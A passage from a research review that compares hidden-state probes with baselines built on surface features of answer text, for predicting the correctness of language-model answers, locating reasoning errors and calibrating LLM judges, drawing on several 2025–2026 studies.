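*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared a probe of hidden states with a baseline that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete. The models being tested wrote conclusions to logic problems. With correctness labels based on keywords, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.870 on new material and the probe had 0.856. With more careful labels from two language models, the baseline's lead widened for a 4-billion-parameter model, to which the baseline brought an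 AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, so the failure was visible in the text. The keyword labels also depended partly on the answer's wording, which made the probe look better than it was, just as a biased grader can inflate the AUROC of token confidence.

A probe can also rank answers to the same question without using any information beyond the words in them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning on synthetic logic puzzles, from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, and a classifier based on word frequencies in the same text did so 75% of the time. On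 all 237 such pairs, the figures were 71% for the probe and 76% for the classifier.

Both classifiers seem to have relied on how soon the model would answer. In 78% of the pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion earlier. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs and on only 52% of the others, which is close to guessing. Timing is a useful clue on these puzzles, but it is the same kind of clue as chain length and may not help on other tasks. On GSM8K, where timing hardly differed between right and wrong answers, the probe was right on 53% of the pairs, with an interval from 45% to 61%.

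Difficulty had a similar effect on comparisons between questions. In Kirin's first experiment, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and token confidence only 0.515. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, token confidence combined with simple facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the proof, reached 0.681, and the probe reached 0.683. Adding the probe to that combination raised its AUROC by 0.053, to 0.734. The interval for this gain, −0.006 to 0.109, includes zero, so hidden states may have added something, but the experiment can't confirm it.

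Subhnil and colleagues tested probes on a harder task, finding the step at which a wrong chain became unrecoverable. They located that step by restarting the model from many points in the chain and checking how often it still reached the right answer. They compared the probes with a baseline that picks a step at a fixed fraction of the chain's length, for example step 15 of 21. On one set of problems, the baseline came within two steps of the target 48% of the time. Two kinds of probe did so 30–36% of the time and scored below the baseline in all 20 runs. On a different set, a third kind, trained directly on the target step, averaged 0.6 or 1.7 points below its baseline, depending on the training setup, and never beat it in ten runs.

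This evidence is about locating errors, not judging whether an answer is right. The target steps are also uncertain, because the researchers estimated them from only 4 to 16 restarts at each point. Still, averaging five of the directly trained probes beat the baseline by 2.6 points under one training setup, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the step.

### Where hidden states add information

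Subhnil and colleagues found that hidden states slightly improved predictions of correctness itself. They used 144,000 chains from each of two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems, with separate problems for training and testing. Their hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the chain backtracks and where the final answer appears, had 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Adding the probe's score to those features raised the classifier's AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041. This gain is statistically clear, and the test is much larger than CLUE's. But the test pools answers to different problems, so it doesn't show how much the probe would help someone choose among 64 answers to one problem.

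Hidden states can also give a better signal of correctness than the verdict a model writes. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964.

Most of that information was available without a probe. The model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no" had an AUROC of 0.887. The difference was larger for valid conclusions, but it was always positive, so the model always answered "yes". Subtracting one fitted number from the difference raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the probe's advantage over this difference shrank from 0.076 to 0.008. A badly placed cutoff may therefore explain some of judges' tendency to accept wrong answers, at least in small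 models that give one-word verdicts.

Plausibility explains much of the result, since a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817 without the premises. But the probe did more than recognise implausible conclusions. Some of the invalid conclusions used the same words and only swapped who did what, and on those the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Villuri and colleagues also tested a task where the model had to follow an ant's moves on a grid, so plausibility gave no help. On short paths, the probe had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the difference between the yes and no scores. On longer paths, which the model couldn't follow, neither was much better than chance.

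*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found that the advantage of hidden-state probes over classifiers based on the question's text differed greatly between models. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. On Kazei's own set of factual questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than the text classifier, which is within the noise. On two other sets, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points better, 5.7 and 2.2 times Qwen's advantage on the same sets. Kazei notes that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently but wrongly, which might have strengthened this signal. About 83% of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left refusals out of the test.

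A signal like this doesn't help choose among 64 answers to one question, because they all start from the same prompt and therefore the same hidden state.

### Cutoffs and new questions

Probes can accept wrong answers as often as judges do. In experiments by Subhnil and colleagues, the larger model's probe accepted about 78% of wrong answers at a cutoff of 0.5, although its scores were well calibrated. About 83% of that model's answers were right, so even a doubtful answer often had a better than even chance of being right. CLUE's boundary lies roughly halfway between its two averages regardless of how common right answers are, which probably helps explain why it rejected more wrong ones.

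The same probe most often missed the errors that persisted when the model tried again. It accepted 80% of wrong answers to problems that the model couldn't solve on repeated attempts, and 81% of those in which one step had ruined the chain. It accepted only 47% of wrong answers when the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested. Semantic entropy also tends to miss mistakes that a model keeps repeating. The probe's training may be partly responsible, because a probe trained on how often restarts succeeded gave the chains ruined by one step lower scores than the recoverable ones, but it was slightly worse at predicting correctness overall.

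Hidden states can also show when to distrust a judge. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on judges' hidden states to predict whether each verdict was right. For a judge based on Llama 70B, the probe had an ECE of 0.025 on correctness questions similar to its training data, compared with 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues' set of paired right and wrong answers, the ECE was 0.077 for the probe and 0.145 for stated confidence. But on RewardBench, an easier set, the probe did worse (0.067 against 0.045) because it underestimated how often the judge was right.

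Radharapu and colleagues found that verdicts with the highest probe scores were more often right than those for which the judge stated the highest confidence, though they did not test whether simple features of the text would have done as well. This is some evidence that the probes can pick out the bad verdicts, which low calibration error alone doesn't show.

Whether a probe works on new questions depends on the model as well as the questions. Kazei trained probes on one set of factual questions and applied them to another set without retraining. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the advantage collapsed. Anyone using a probe on unfamiliar questions therefore needs some labelled answers to those questions, as well as access to the hidden states of the model or of another model that can process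 its text.
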